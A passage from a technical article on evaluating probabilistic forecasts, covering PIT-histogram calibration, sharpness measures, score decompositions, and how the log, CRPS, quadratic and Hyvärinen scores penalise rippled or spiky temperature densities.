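| Unfocused | 1.52 | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 1.91 | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

We can check two rows exactly. A correct normal forecast with variance v has an expected log score of ½ ln(2πv) + ½ and an expected CRPS of √(v/π). These formulas give 1.42 and 0.564 for the ideal forecaster, and 1.77 and 0.798 for the climatological one. The simulated averages are slightly lower by chance.

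The climatological forecaster's histogram is flat because N(0,2) is a correct description of the outcomes for someone who does not know μ. For the unfocused forecaster, two errors cancel exactly. Measure everything from μ, so that the outcome follows N(0,1). When τ = 1, the PIT is at or below p if the outcome is at or below the number a for which ½(Φ(a) + Φ(a − 1)) = p. When τ = −1, the forecast has the same shape but lies one unit lower, so the cut-off is a − 1. Averaging the two cases gives

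P(Z ≤ p) = ½(Φ(a) + Φ(a − 1)) = p.

Marginal calibration fails, though, because the average forecast has variance 2.5 while the outcomes have variance 2. Outcomes above 3 occur 1.7% of the time, but the forecasts give them an average probability of 2.9%.

Hamill's forecaster is only approximately calibrated. The lowest tenth of the histogram holds 22% of the PIT values for the student whose mean is too high, 4% for the one whose mean is too low, and 5% for the one whose distribution is too wide. The average is 10.1%, compared with 10% under exact calibration. Gneiting and colleagues calculate that the CDF of the PIT values never differs from the uniform CDF by more than 0.0032, so even 10,000 outcomes are too few to reveal the error.

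A forecaster can produce a flat PIT histogram without knowing anything about the weather. Suppose the forecaster draws a random number U uniformly between 0 and 1 each day, gives probability U to −100°C and puts the rest on +100°C. At any real temperature the predicted CDF equals U, so the PIT values are uniform and independent, but the expected CRPS is about 67°C. This example is unrealistic, but subtler ones are possible, and Taylor (2020), in *A Strategic Predictive Distribution for Tests of Probabilistic Calibration*, argues that strategically designed forecasts should not be able to manipulate a calibration test.

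Gneiting and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in real data. They compared 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm on the Oregon-Washington border. A simple method that added the 19 most recent forecast errors to the latest observation had a flat histogram but the worst CRPS, 1.20 metres per second. An autoregressive model, which predicts from recent values of the series, had a humped histogram but a better CRPS of 1.12. The best method also used measurements from two nearby weather towers. It had a flat histogram and a CRPS of 0.97, and its 90% intervals were on average 5.3 metres per second wide, against 6.6 for the autoregressive model and 7.5 for the simple method.

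Rough densities can also have nearly flat PIT histograms. In the earlier example, the forecast for tomorrow's temperature has a small ripple in its CDF. If the unrippled normal distribution is correct, the CDF of the PIT values differs from the uniform CDF by at most 0.004, so each of ten bins holds between 9.2% and 10.8% of the values. A ten-bin histogram would barely show the large swings in the density. Much finer bins could reveal the ripple, with enough outcomes.

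### "Maximise sharpness subject to calibration"

Gneiting and colleagues concluded from their simulation that a good forecaster should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. They conjectured that this goal is equivalent to finding the ideal forecast, but deliberately left open which kind of calibration the conjecture requires.

Probabilistic calibration is not enough, because the sharpest forecaster with a flat PIT histogram can be one who is wrong every day. Suppose the true distribution is normal with mean 0, and its standard deviation is 1 on odd days and ¼ on even days. A forecaster reports an equal mixture of mean-zero normals, with standard deviations 1 and ½ on odd days and ½ and ¼ on even days. The PIT values are exactly uniform over odd and even days together, by the same cancellation as for the unfocused forecaster. Yet the forecasts are sharper than the true distributions,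 with an average variance of 0.39 compared with 0.53.

Mitchell and Wallis (2011), in *Evaluating density forecasts*, object that the simulation is a poor basis for the maxim. Each day's weather in the simulation is independent of the last, whereas values in economic and weather series usually depend on past values. If warm days tend to follow warm days, the climatological forecaster's PIT values are correlated over time, and a standard test for independence can detect this. They give a more realistic example in which existing methods distinguish between the competing forecasts, and conclude in the working-paper version that a subsidiary criterion of sharpness is unnecessary.

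Tsyplakov (2011), in a comment also titled *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, accepts part of this but disputes the reliance on PIT tests. Uniform and independent PIT values guarantee an ideal one-step forecast only if the forecaster uses just the past of the series. A forecaster who has other information, such as a related series, can pass tests of both properties while using that information poorly. Conversely, ideal forecasts made several steps ahead generally have dependent PIT values.

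One of Tsyplakov's examples is a series in which each value is a thoroughly scrambled function of the previous one, plus a little noise. Every value follows N(0,1), and if a forecaster always predicts N(0,1), ordinary tests find no pattern in the PIT values. But a forecaster who knew the scrambling formula could give a far narrower distribution and score far better. Comparing scores would reveal the difference only if someone had thought of the better forecast.

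Tsyplakov also proves the conjecture for auto-calibrated forecasts. The proof is short. As before, let H(F) be the expected penalty of an honest report. If a forecaster is auto-calibrated, then among the days with forecast F the outcomes follow F, so the average penalty on those days is H(F). Over all days,

mean score = average of H(F).

For the log score, H is called the entropy. For both the log score and the CRPS, H decreases as a normal distribution gets narrower, so it measures lack of sharpness. Under a proper score, the best auto-calibrated forecaster is therefore the one whose forecasts are sharpest on average, as measured by that score's H.

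This proof supports the maxim, but it also supports much of Mitchell and Wallis's conclusion. A proper score already combines calibration and sharpness, and Tsyplakov agrees that a separate sharpness criterion seems somewhat excessive. Forecasters can seldom apply the maxim as stated, because perfect auto-calibration is rarely achievable. Comparing proper scores is enough to choose between forecasters, while interval widths help explain why one scored better. In *Probabilistic Forecasting*, Gneiting and Katzfuss (2014) later added "on the basis of the available information set" to the maxim. This makes clear that a forecaster can legitimately sharpen a calibrated forecast only by using more information or using it better.

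### Splitting a mean score into three parts

The same reasoning gives a formula for forecasters who are not calibrated. Let G be the long-run distribution of the outcomes, and let R be the recalibrated forecast, meaning the true distribution of outcomes among days with forecast F. Write S(F), S(R) and S(G) for the long-run mean scores of someone who reports F, R or G. Adding and subtracting S(R) and S(G) gives

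S(F) = [S(F) − S(R)] − [S(G) − S(R)] + S(G).

The term S(F) − S(R) is miscalibration, the cost of reporting F when its own track record supports R. The term S(G) − S(R) is discrimination, the benefit of being able to tell one day from another. The last term, S(G), is uncertainty, the score of the climatological forecaster. So

mean score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Miscalibration and discrimination cannot be negative under a proper score. The outcomes follow R given F, so reporting R scores at least as well on average as reporting F or G. Miscalibration is zero for an auto-calibrated forecaster, and discrimination is zero if the forecasts contain no information about the outcome.

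Allan Murphy introduced this split in 1973 for yes-or-no events. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) extends it to all forecasts that a proper score can evaluate, and calls discrimination "resolution". Pohle illustrates it with the same weather state μ as before and adds a forecaster who sees only m = μ + ν, where the random noise ν has mean 0 and variance ½ in the calculations below. This forecaster reports N(m,1) as if m were exact. The table gives the log score, for which uncertainty is 1.77.

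| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Mean log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0 | 0.35 | 1.42 |
| Climatological | 0 | 0 | 1.77 |
| Sign-reversed | 2.00 | 0.35 | 3.42 |
| Noisily informed | 0.11 | 0.20 | 1.67 |
| Noisily informed, recalibrated | 0 | 0.20 | 1.56 |

The sign-reversed forecaster has the worst score but as much information as the ideal one. A user who noticed the pattern could reverse the signs and recover the ideal forecast. No similar correction would work for the climatological forecaster, who needs better information.

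The split is harder to compute for real forecasts, because R is the distribution of outcomes given an entire forecast distribution, and few forecasts repeat. Pohle therefore estimates the split for single features such as the mean or a quantile. Gneiting and Resin do this with isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing relation between forecasts and outcomes and ensures that neither estimated term is negative. In the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, Pohle finds no sign of miscalibration in the mean forecasts of inflation and GDP growth. These forecasts are much less accurate for the next quarter than for the current one, entirely because of lower discrimination. For the Bank of England's quantile forecasts, discrimination declines towards zero at longer horizons, and miscalibration often rises.

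### When a wider forecast is better

Among auto-calibrated forecasters, the sharper one scores better. But the noisily informed forecaster does better with a wider forecast. The difference between m and the outcome has variance 1.5, because it includes the noise as well as the weather's own variation, but the forecaster reports a variance of only 1. Raising the reported variance to 1.5 lowers the mean log score from 1.67 to 1.62. The full correction also moves the mean towards the climate mean, from m to ⅔m, because an extreme signal is partly noise. The best variance is then 4/3, and the score falls to 1.56. This forecast is less sharp than the original, with a standard deviation of 1.15 instead of 1.

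Recalibration removes the error without losing information, so sharpness and calibration do not yet conflict. A trade-off arises when a forecaster cannot recalibrate, perhaps because there are too few past forecasts to learn from. The forecaster must then choose between using noisy information and ignoring it. In this example, the uncorrected forecaster has a better log score than the climatological one only if the variance of the noise is below ln 2, or about 0.69. Under squared error for the mean alone, the limit is 1, because that score does not penalise the forecaster for stating too small a variance.

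Pohle compares this to choosing between an economic model with many variables and one with few. The larger model contains more information, but it has more parameters to estimate and more ways to be wrong. A compromise is to mix the model's density with the long-run distribution. *Early warning with calibrated and sharper probabilistic forecasts* (Machete, 2013) examines this approach for misspecified nonlinear models. The mixture is usually wider than the model's forecast, and it protects against outcomes that the model wrongly treats as nearly impossible.

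### What counts as sharp

Gneiting and colleagues measure sharpness mainly by the average width of prediction intervals and use box plots to show how much the width varies from day to day. Variance and entropy are common alternatives. All three measures rank normal distributions in the same order, but they can rank densities with several peaks or many spikes differently.

Syrjänen (2025), in *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models*, proposes an index that runs from 0 for a uniform distribution to 1 for complete certainty. For n categories, we sort the probabilities from smallest to largest, p₁ to pₙ, and compute

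∑ pⱼ · (2j − n − 1)/(n − 1).

With four categories, a forecast of ½, ½, 0 and 0 has an index of 0.67, and one of ¾, ¼, 0 and 0 has an index of 0.83. The order of the categories does not matter. For a density, the method sorts the heights in the same way, over a bounded range that the user must choose.

Four temperature forecasts show how the measures differ. The "even" forecast spreads its probability evenly over 6–10°C. The "comb" covers the same range but puts all its probability in 40 strips, each 0.05°C wide, separated by gaps of the same width. The "narrow" forecast spreads its probability evenly over 7–9°C. The "two-block" forecast, from the earlier cold-front example, puts half its probability on 4–5°C and half on 11–12°C. Syrjänen's index uses a range from −2°C to 18°C.

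| Forecast | 90% interval width | Standard deviation | ∫ F(1 − F) | Entropy | Syrjänen's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 3.6 | 1.15 | 0.67 | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| Comb | 3.6 | 1.15 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Narrow | 1.8 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Two-block | 7.8 | 3.51 | 1.83 | 0.69 | 0.90 |

Smaller values mean a sharper forecast, except for Syrjänen's index, for which larger values mean a sharper one. The comb is no sharper than the even forecast by interval width, standard deviation and the CRPS's measure of spread, but it is as sharp as the narrow forecast by entropy and Syrjänen's index. Entropy and Syrjänen's index depend only on how much of the temperature scale the forecast covers at each density, and the comb leaves half its range empty. If we made the strips thinner, the comb's entropy could fall without limit while the interval width stayed at about 3.6°C.

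Syrjänen argues that sharpness should not depend on where the probability lies, and the two-block forecast best supports that view. Its standard deviation is the largest of the four, yet it rules out almost every temperature outside two short ranges, which can help someone decide whether to protect plants from frost. The comb's entropy is just as low, but even a correct prediction that the temperature will be 8.02°C and not 8.07°C would help hardly anyone.

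If the comb's detail is false, its low entropy reflects only misplaced confidence. Suppose temperatures are spread evenly over 6–10°C. Half the outcomes then fall in the comb's gaps, where its density is zero, so its mean log score is infinite, although its CRPS is almost the same as the even forecast's. Sharpness does not depend on the outcomes, so entropy alone cannot distinguish a forecaster who has found real detail from one whose density is full of noise. If a forecast's entropy is much lower than its interval width would suggest, its density probably has either separate peaks or spikes, and a plot will usually show which.

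## How different scores respond to a rough density

A proper score, unlike a measure of sharpness, depends on the outcomes, and on average it penalises false detail. The penalty varies enormously between scores, as we can calculate for a single example.

### The cost of one ripple

Suppose that tomorrow's maximum, measured as a deviation from 8°C, follows N(0,1), with density g. A forecaster reports

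f(y) = g(y) · (1 + 0.8 cos(10y)).

The factor in brackets swings between 0.2 and 1.8 and repeats every 0.63°C. The forecast density is 0.72 at 8°C and falls below 0.08 within a third of a degree on either side. Because the peaks and troughs cancel, the area, mean and standard deviation are correct to many decimal places. The CDF is off by at most about 3 percentage points.

On a given day, the log score of the rippled forecast exceeds that of the true density by −ln(1 + 0.8 cos(10y)). The ripple is short compared with the width of the normal curve, so outcomes fall almost evenly over its cycle, and we can average over the angle θ = 10y. Since

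1 + 0.8 cos θ = 0.8 · (1 + cos θ + ¼) = 0.8 · |1 + ½e^(iθ)|²,

and the logarithm of the last factor averages to zero over a full cycle, the score gap is −ln 0.8 = 0.223. In the interpretation that Du recommends, the rippled forecast gives the outcomes, in geometric mean, 80% of the density that the true distribution gives them.

For the quadratic score, the squared error of the density is 0.64 g² cos²(10y). The squared cosine averages ½ and ∫g² is 0.282, so the gap is 0.32 × 0.282 = 0.090.

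The CRPS gap uses the CDF, which is the running total of the density. A running total of a wave with frequency 10 has a tenth of the wave's height, so

F(x) − G(x) ≈ 0.8 g(x) sin(10x) / 10.

Squaring and integrating gives the quadratic gap divided by 100, or about 0.0009. The best attainable CRPS is 0.564, so the ripple makes the score only 0.16% worse.

We can repeat the calculation for a ripple of any depth a and any frequency w high enough to fit several cycles under the normal curve.

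| Score | Score gap | With a = 0.8, w = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Log | −ln( (1 + √(1 − a²)) / 2 ) | 0.223 |
| Quadratic | 0.141 a² | 0.090 |
| CRPS | 0.141 a² / w² | 0.0009 |

The log and quadratic gaps depend on how deep the ripple is, not how fine it is. A shallow ripple with a = 0.2 has a log score gap of 0.010, and one whose troughs touch zero has a gap of 0.69. The CRPS gap depends on depth too, but it also shrinks as the ripple gets finer. The ripple we added to the CDF in the first section had a frequency of about 50, and its gaps are 0.040 for the quadratic score and 0.000016 for the CRPS.

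### Errors at different frequencies

The ripple is a simple case of a general rule. The characteristic function of a distribution is the average of e^(itY), or cos(tY) + i sin(tY), for each frequency t. It measures how strongly the density contains waves of length 2π/t. Let D(t) be the difference between the characteristic functions of the forecast and the true distribution. By Parseval's theorem, which equates the integral of a squared function with the integral of its squared frequency components,

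quadratic gap = (1/2π) ∫ |D(t)|² dt

CRPS gap = (1/2π) ∫ |D(t)|² / t² dt.

The division by t² arises because taking a running total divides a wave's height by its frequency, and the height is then squared. For the ripple, D(t) consists of two humps at t = 10 and t = −10, so the CRPS gap is about a hundredth of the quadratic gap. A forecast with the right shape but a slightly wrong mean has its largest errors near t = 1, where dividing by t² makes little difference. When |t| is below 1, the division enlarges errors, so the CRPS gives extra weight to broad misplacements of probability.

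Waghmare and Ziegel give the result for a wider family called kernel scores, which compare distributions using the distances between values. If a kernel score treats all parts of the scale alike, its gap is a weighted integral of |D(t)|², apart from a possible term for the squared error of the mean. Energy scores are a subfamily that raises the absolute distance between two values to a power β between 0 and 2. Their weight is proportional to 1/|t|^(1+β), and β = 1 gives the CRPS.

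A smaller β therefore makes an energy score more sensitive to fine detail. With β = 1.5, the ripple worsens the score as much as an error of 0.02°C in the mean would. The equivalent error is 0.06°C with β = 1 and 0.12°C with β = 0.5.

Some kernel scores discount fine detail much more steeply. If the kernel is a normal curve with standard deviation 1, the weight at frequency t is proportional to e^(−t²/2), and the ripple worsens the expected score by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, close to the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. This score is still strictly proper, because strict propriety requires the gap in expected score to be positive but sets no minimum size for it.

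In *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) compared pretrained models that predict a number from a table of data. Across models and datasets, scores based on the density correlated more strongly with each other than with energy scores. Frequency weights may help explain this pattern, but the two groups' different treatment of outliers may also contribute.

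### The Hyvärinen score

A score can also give fine detail more weight than the quadratic score does. The Hyvärinen score, which Aapo Hyvärinen introduced in 2005, uses the first two derivatives of the log density at the outcome:

2 (ln f)″(y) + ( (ln f)′(y) )².

This is the form in Ehm and Gneiting (2012), in *Local Proper Scoring Rules of Order Two*; Waghmare and Ziegel use half of it. The score gap is the average squared error in the slope of the log density,

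∫ g(y) · ( (ln f)′(y) − (ln g)′(y) )² dy,

known as the Fisher information distance. Differentiating a wave multiplies its height by its frequency, which is the opposite of what a running total does. For the ripple, the error in the slope is −8 sin(10y) / (1 + 0.8 cos(10y)), and the gap is

w² · ( 1/√(1 − a²) − 1 ) = 100 · (1/0.6 − 1) = 66.7.

An honest report of N(0,1) has an expected penalty of −1, so the ripple accounts for almost all of the score. Doubling the frequency would raise the gap to 267.

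Statisticians value the Hyvärinen score mainly because multiplying the density by a constant leaves the score unchanged, so they can fit a model without first calculating the total area under its curve. This property is a drawback for forecasts with two peaks. Ehm and Gneiting, adapting an example by Peter Huber, consider densities that fall to zero at one point, with probability α on one side and 1 − α on the other. Changing α multiplies each side by a constant, so the slope of the log density stays the same. In the cold-front example, if the density touched zero between the two peaks, a forecast of 50% for each peak would get the same Hyvärinen penalty as one of 90% and 10%, whatever the outcome. Ehm and Gneiting exclude such cases by requiring densities to be positive everywhere, but if the density between the peaks were very low, the score would still be nearly insensitive to how the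 forecast divides probability between them.

The score is also sensitive to outliers. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals (y − μ)²/σ⁴ − 2/σ², so halving σ multiplies the first term by 16. Ehm and Gneiting calculated the score for 48-hour temperature forecasts in the Pacific Northwest. A normal curve with the mean and variance of the raw five-member ensemble, whose spread was often far too small, had a mean penalty of about 11,400. After statistical correction, the mean penalty was about −0.1.

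Ehm and Gneiting characterise all the proper scores that use the density and its first two derivatives at the outcome, under some conditions on the densities. There are infinitely many, and some penalise fine ripples less heavily than the Hyvärinen score does. The penalty under their log cosh score approaches ln 2, or 0.69, as the slope of the log density gets steeper. It averaged 0.23 for the uncorrected ensemble. In our example, the log cosh gap would level off at about 1.07 as the ripple got finer, whereas the Hyvärinen gap would grow without limit.

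### A reversal of rank

The rippled forecast has the right mean but a badly wrong density. A second forecaster reports a smooth normal distribution with the right standard deviation and a mean 0.1°C too high. The last column of the table gives the error in the mean that would worsen the score as much as the ripple does.

| Score | Ripple | Mean wrong by 0.1°C | Error in the mean equal to the ripple |
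|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.0009 | 0.0028 | 0.06°C |
| Log | 0.223 | 0.005 | 0.67°C |
| Quadratic | 0.090 | 0.0014 | 0.84°C |
| Hyvärinen | 66.7 | 0.01 | 8.2°C |

The CRPS ranks the rippled forecast first, and the other three scores rank the smooth one first.

Each ranking is right for a different use of the forecast. The rippled forecast is better for someone who loses money in proportion to the temperature error, because its probabilities for every range of a few degrees are almost exactly right. But the smooth forecast is much better for someone who needs the probability of a range 0.3°C wide. For example, the true chance of a temperature within 0.15°C of 8°C is 12%, and the smooth forecast gives 12% while the rippled one gives 18%.

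The ranking under the energy scores also depends on β. With β = 0.5, the ripple worsens the score as much as an error of 0.12°C in the mean, so the smooth forecast ranks first, while with β = 1 it ranks second. Landsgesell and colleagues show the same kind of reversal in forecasts without ripples. They score single-number forecasts, for which an energy score is the average of the absolute error raised to the power β. One forecast is wrong by 0.1 everywhere, and another is exactly right except on a fifteenth of the range, where it is wrong by 2. The second is better when β is below about 0.9, and the first is better when β is above that.

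Such disagreements may not be common. Ehm and Gneiting compared two ways of correcting the ensemble on 23,691 forecasts from the Pacific Northwest data. One method fits a single normal curve, and the other mixes five normal curves, one for each ensemble member. The single curve did slightly better under all five scores used, which were the log (2.486 against 2.502), Hyvärinen, log cosh, quadratic and spherical scores. In Ehm and Gneiting's experience, scores that depend only on the density near the outcome generally give similar results to scores that do not. But both methods produce smooth densities, so the agreement between scores here is little evidence of how they would compare a smooth density with a jagged one. The comparison also did not include the CRPS.

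### How many outcomes reveal the ripple

Whether we can detect a CRPS gap of 0.0009 between the rippled forecast and the true density depends on how much the daily differences in score vary. If we score both on the same days and subtract, the daily CRPS difference has a standard deviation of only 0.0035. The mean difference over n days has a standard error of 0.0035/√n, and the expected difference is twice this standard error when n is about 59. By the same criterion, the log score needs about 43 outcomes, the quadratic score 58 and the Hyvärinen score 57. The Hyvärinen gap is over 70,000 times as large as the CRPS gap, but the standard deviation of its daily differences is larger by about the same factor, so the two scores need about the same number of outcomes.

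The log score needs the fewest outcomes here because the difference in log score is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, this ratio gives the most powerful test for deciding between two fully specified distributions.

In practice, nobody has the true density to compare with. Two real forecasts differ in many ways, and most of the differences affect the CRPS far more than a ripple does. Suppose the rippled forecaster and a smooth forecaster both get the mean wrong by a random amount each day, with a standard deviation of 0.3°C, and their errors are unrelated. The errors worsen both scores by the same amount on average, so the long-run difference in score is still due only to the ripple. The third column gives the number of outcomes needed in this case.

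| Score | Outcomes needed against the true density | Outcomes needed against a smooth forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 43 | 58 |
| Quadratic | 58 | 66 |
| Hyvärinen | 57 | 57 |
| CRPS | 59 | about 290,000 |

The errors in the means give the daily CRPS difference a standard deviation of 0.24, about 270 times the ripple's penalty, so detecting the ripple with the CRPS would take nearly 800 years of daily forecasts. For the log score, the same errors add noise with a standard deviation of 0.43, about twice the ripple's penalty of 0.223, so the number of outcomes needed rises only a little. If the rippled forecaster has an average advantage in the mean of more than 0.06°C, that advantage outweighs the ripple under the CRPS, and more data would make the rippled forecaster's lead more certain.

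Day-to-day changes in uncertainty can hide the ripple further. Stretching a forecast and the true distribution by the same factor c multiplies the CRPS gap by c, leaves the log gap unchanged, and divides the quadratic gap by c and the Hyvärinen gap by c². An average CRPS therefore depends mostly on the least predictable days. In *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, Bolin and Wallin (2019) simulate 2,000 outcomes with mean 0 and a variance that is 4/7 with probability 7/8 and 4 otherwise. Three of their imperfect forecasters issue the same distribution every time.

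| Forecaster | Rank by CRPS | Rank by log score | Rank by Hyvärinen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run mixture of the two variances | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Always variance 4/7 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Always variance 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Each of the three scores ranks the three forecasters in a different order, although all three densities are smooth. The rankings exclude a fourth forecaster, who knows the variance each time and is best under every score.

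Bolin and Wallin propose a scaled CRPS, which divides the CRPS by its expected value under the forecast and adds a term that keeps the score proper. The scaling gives predictable and unpredictable days equal weight, but it does not make the score more sensitive to fine detail. By our calculation, the ripple worsens the scaled CRPS by 0.0008 and the 0.1°C error in the mean worsens it by 0.0025, so the rippled forecast still ranks first.

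### Spikes on values that repeat

The CRPS penalizes false detail only lightly, while the log score can reward one kind of roughness, narrow spikes at recurring values, without limit. Exact values can recur because of rounding or because the quantity sometimes doesn't change, like an interest rate that a central bank leaves where it is.

Suppose the temperature still follows N(0,1), but the thermometer rounds it to the nearest degree. A forecaster who reports the smooth normal density has a mean log score of 1.46. Another forecaster moves 10% of the probability into narrow spikes at the whole degrees, in proportion to how often each degree occurs.

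| Width of each spike | Mean log score |
|---|---|
| No spikes | 1.46 |
| 0.1°C | 0.82 |
| 0.01°C | −0.93 |
| 0.001°C | −3.16 |

Once the spikes are narrow, making them ten times narrower lowers the penalty by about another ln 10, or 2.3, so no width is best. The forecaster has learned nothing about the weather, only that the thermometer rounds its readings. A real improvement, such as correcting an error of half a degree in the mean, lowers the penalty by only 0.125.

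The log score can reward a spike even at a value that rarely recurs. A forecaster who moves 1% of the probability into a spike loses only 0.01 on a day when the outcome misses it. If one exact value near the centre of the distribution occurs one day in a hundred, a spike there a millionth of a degree wide improves the mean log score by about 0.09, and a narrower spike would improve it more.

The log score's guarantee does not cover rounded outcomes, because they have no density. The CRPS limits the benefit of spikes. The true CDF of the rounded temperature is a staircase, and replacing the smooth normal CDF with this staircase lowers the mean CRPS by 0.023. Moving 10% of the probability into spikes lowers it by less than 0.005, however narrow the spikes are. The quadratic score does not protect against spikes if the forecaster adjusts their total probability as they narrow, because it also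 contains the density at the outcome.

Machine-learning researchers meet the same problem when they fit densities to digital images, whose pixels take only whole values from 0 to 255. *Learning Discrete Distributions by Dequantization* (2020) notes that a continuous density fitted to such data by maximum likelihood, which amounts to minimising the log score, may reach arbitrarily high likelihoods. The remedy, called dequantization, is to add random noise to each value, uniform over the width of the rounding interval. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) describes this as standard practice.

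The remedy works because of a simple bound. If k is the rounded value and u is the noise, then, because the logarithm is concave,

average over u of −ln f(k + u) ≥ −ln ∫ f(k + u) du.

The integral on the right is the probability that the forecast gives to the whole rounding interval. *Flow++* (2019) explains that a density therefore cannot gain by concentrating on the recorded values, because its score can never beat that of a forecast made of ordinary probabilities. In the thermometer example, the mean penalty cannot fall below 1.46. With noise, the smooth forecast scores 1.50 and the one with spikes 0.01°C wide scores 1.58, so the spikes now make the score worse.

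Adding noise to the data may not stop bins from collapsing in a model with adjustable bin widths. *AdaCat* (2022), which introduces a histogram model of this kind, reports that bins collapsed even on continuous data, and that adding one random draw of noise at a time did not prevent this. Averaging each outcome over a small interval exactly, instead of by random draws, did help.

The forecast may also contain point masses of its own. A model that predicts a list of quantiles sometimes gives the same value at several levels, and the implied density there is infinite. The benchmark *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) therefore interpolates the CDF and divides it into bins of equal width before computing any density-based score, but computes the CRPS from the original forecast. This makes the comparison possible, but the density-based scores depend partly on the bin width, and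 a ripple much finer than the bins would disappear before scoring.

### False detail and true detail

If the temperature instead has the rippled density and the forecaster reports the smooth normal curve, the CRPS and quadratic gaps stay the same, because both are symmetric in the forecast and the truth. The other two gaps are somewhat smaller than before, at 0.177 for the log score and 40 for the Hyvärinen score. Under all four scores, the rough forecast now beats the smooth one. A strictly proper score thus has no built-in preference for smooth densities. It penalises a forecast for adding a false ripple or omitting a real one, by an amount that depends on the score.

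A forecaster may be unsure whether the ripple is real. The expected penalty is then an average over the possible densities, so the best report under any proper score is the average of those densities, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is. A forecaster who gives the ripple a 50% chance should report a ripple of half the depth, 1 + 0.4 cos(10y). If the forecaster is certain that there are peaks 0.63°C apart but has no idea where they lie, averaging over all their possible positions gives exactly the smooth normal curve. Proper scores therefore often lead to a smooth forecast even when the true density may be rough, because a forecaster should report narrow peaks only with some evidence of where they are.

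## Plots and measures of smoothness

A forecaster should report narrow peaks only with evidence of where they are, so anyone who receives a jagged density needs to know how rough it is and whether past outcomes support the roughness. The rippled forecast from the last section, g(y) · (1 + 0.8 cos(10y)), where g is the density of N(0,1), is a good test case because we can calculate the result of each check.

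### Plotting the density

A plot of the CDF hides most of the roughness, so a density plot is useful too. On a linear axis, the ripple shrinks towards the tails. About 3°C from the centre, the density moves between 0.001 and 0.008, which is too little to see. On a logarithmic axis, the ripple has the same height everywhere, so the plot shows whether it continues in the tails. The logarithmic axis also exaggerates roughness at temperatures that almost never occur, so it helps to plot the density on both axes.

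Many plotting programs simulate values from the forecast and draw a kernel-smoothed density of them instead of the forecast's own density. Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, warn that the default settings tend to smooth too much and can hide jumps, bounds and spikes. In one of their examples, a fifth of the values equal exactly 1 and the rest follow N(0,1), but the plot shows a bump at 1 instead of a spike.

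Silverman's rule of thumb, a common default, sets the bandwidth for a roughly normal sample of n values to about 0.9 standard deviations divided by the fifth root of n. For 1,000 values from the rippled forecast, that is 0.23°C, and smoothing by this much cuts the depth of the ripple from 0.8 to 0.07. A bandwidth of 0.05°C would leave most of the ripple in place, but the rule gives a bandwidth that small only with nearly two million values. If the forecast has a formula, it is much safer to plot the formula.

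When only simulated values are available, Säilynoja and colleagues suggest testing the plot by treating its curve as a forecast of the simulated values it was drawn from and checking whether the PIT values are uniform. This test detected the hidden spike, but it is weak at detecting fine ripples because it compares CDFs. With 1,000 values, a standard Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at the 5% level rejects only when the largest gap between the CDFs is at least about 0.043, and smoothing away the ripple creates a gap of only 0.03.

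A quantile dot plot is often preferred. It stacks 100 dots at the forecast's quantiles and needs no bandwidth. Each dot stands for 1% of the probability, so the plot doesn't show finer detail.

Overlaying the forecasts for neighbouring days or places shows whether bumps persist. Bumps that come and go at random are probably sampling noise. Bumps that stay at the same temperature could be real, but they could also come from shared training data. For example, *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (Walz, Henzi and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that turns a single-number forecast into a distribution by weighting past outcomes. At one grid point over Poland, the 5,114 past temperatures take only 76 distinct values, so every forecast there puts its probability on values from the same 76. Bumps that move with the centre of the forecast suggest that the method adds the same past errors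 to each new prediction. Refitting the model on different years and plotting again helps to separate real bumps from these artefacts.

### PIT histograms with few and many bins

Suppose the outcomes follow N(0,1) and the forecaster reports the rippled density every day. With five bins, the PIT histogram has 22%, 21%, 14%, 21% and 22% of the values in each bin. This shallow U usually indicates that forecasts are too narrow, but here the forecast's standard deviation is correct. With twenty bins, each should hold 5% of the values, but the shares swing back and forth between 3% and 11%, which points to the ripples in the forecast density.

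More bins also mean more random unevenness. Heinrich (2020), in *On the number of bins in a rank histogram*, had more than 15 statisticians judge whether 432 histograms looked uniform, and used their answers to estimate how often people would reject a perfectly calibrated forecast by eye. With 100 outcomes, the estimated rate was about a third for nine bins and about 5% for five. With 50 outcomes, it was about a third even for five bins.

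Heinrich recommends at most about ten bins, which are enough to show slopes and U-shapes. Showing a fine ripple takes more bins, and therefore more outcomes. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, advises increasing the number of bins in proportion to the number of outcomes. With 1,000 outcomes and twenty bins, a bin's count typically varies by about 7 around the expected 50, so a count of 110 stands out.

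Formal tests avoid the choice of bins, but most assume that the PIT values are independent. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (Tesso and Vehtari, 2026) studies the common practice of leaving out one observation at a time and predicting it from the rest. The resulting PIT values depend on each other and vary less than independent ones would, so the standard confidence bands are too wide and miscalibration can go unnoticed.

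If a ripple's peaks lie in a different random position each day, the histogram is almost perfectly flat however many bins it has, because the errors cancel as they do for the unfocused forecaster. The log score is still worse by 0.223. Noise in an ensemble usually moves from day to day, so a flat histogram is poor evidence that the individual densities are free of noise.

### Five measures of roughness

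The table gives five measures of smoothness for the normal density, the rippled density and an honest two-peaked forecast for a day when a cold front may or may not arrive. The two-peaked forecast is an equal mixture of two normal densities, each with standard deviation 1°C, centred 7°C apart. We calculated the values ourselves.

| Measure | Formula | Unit | N(0,1) | Rippled | Two-peaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
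| Integrated squared second derivative | ∫ f″(x)² dx | °C⁻⁵ | 0.21 | 930 | 0.11 |
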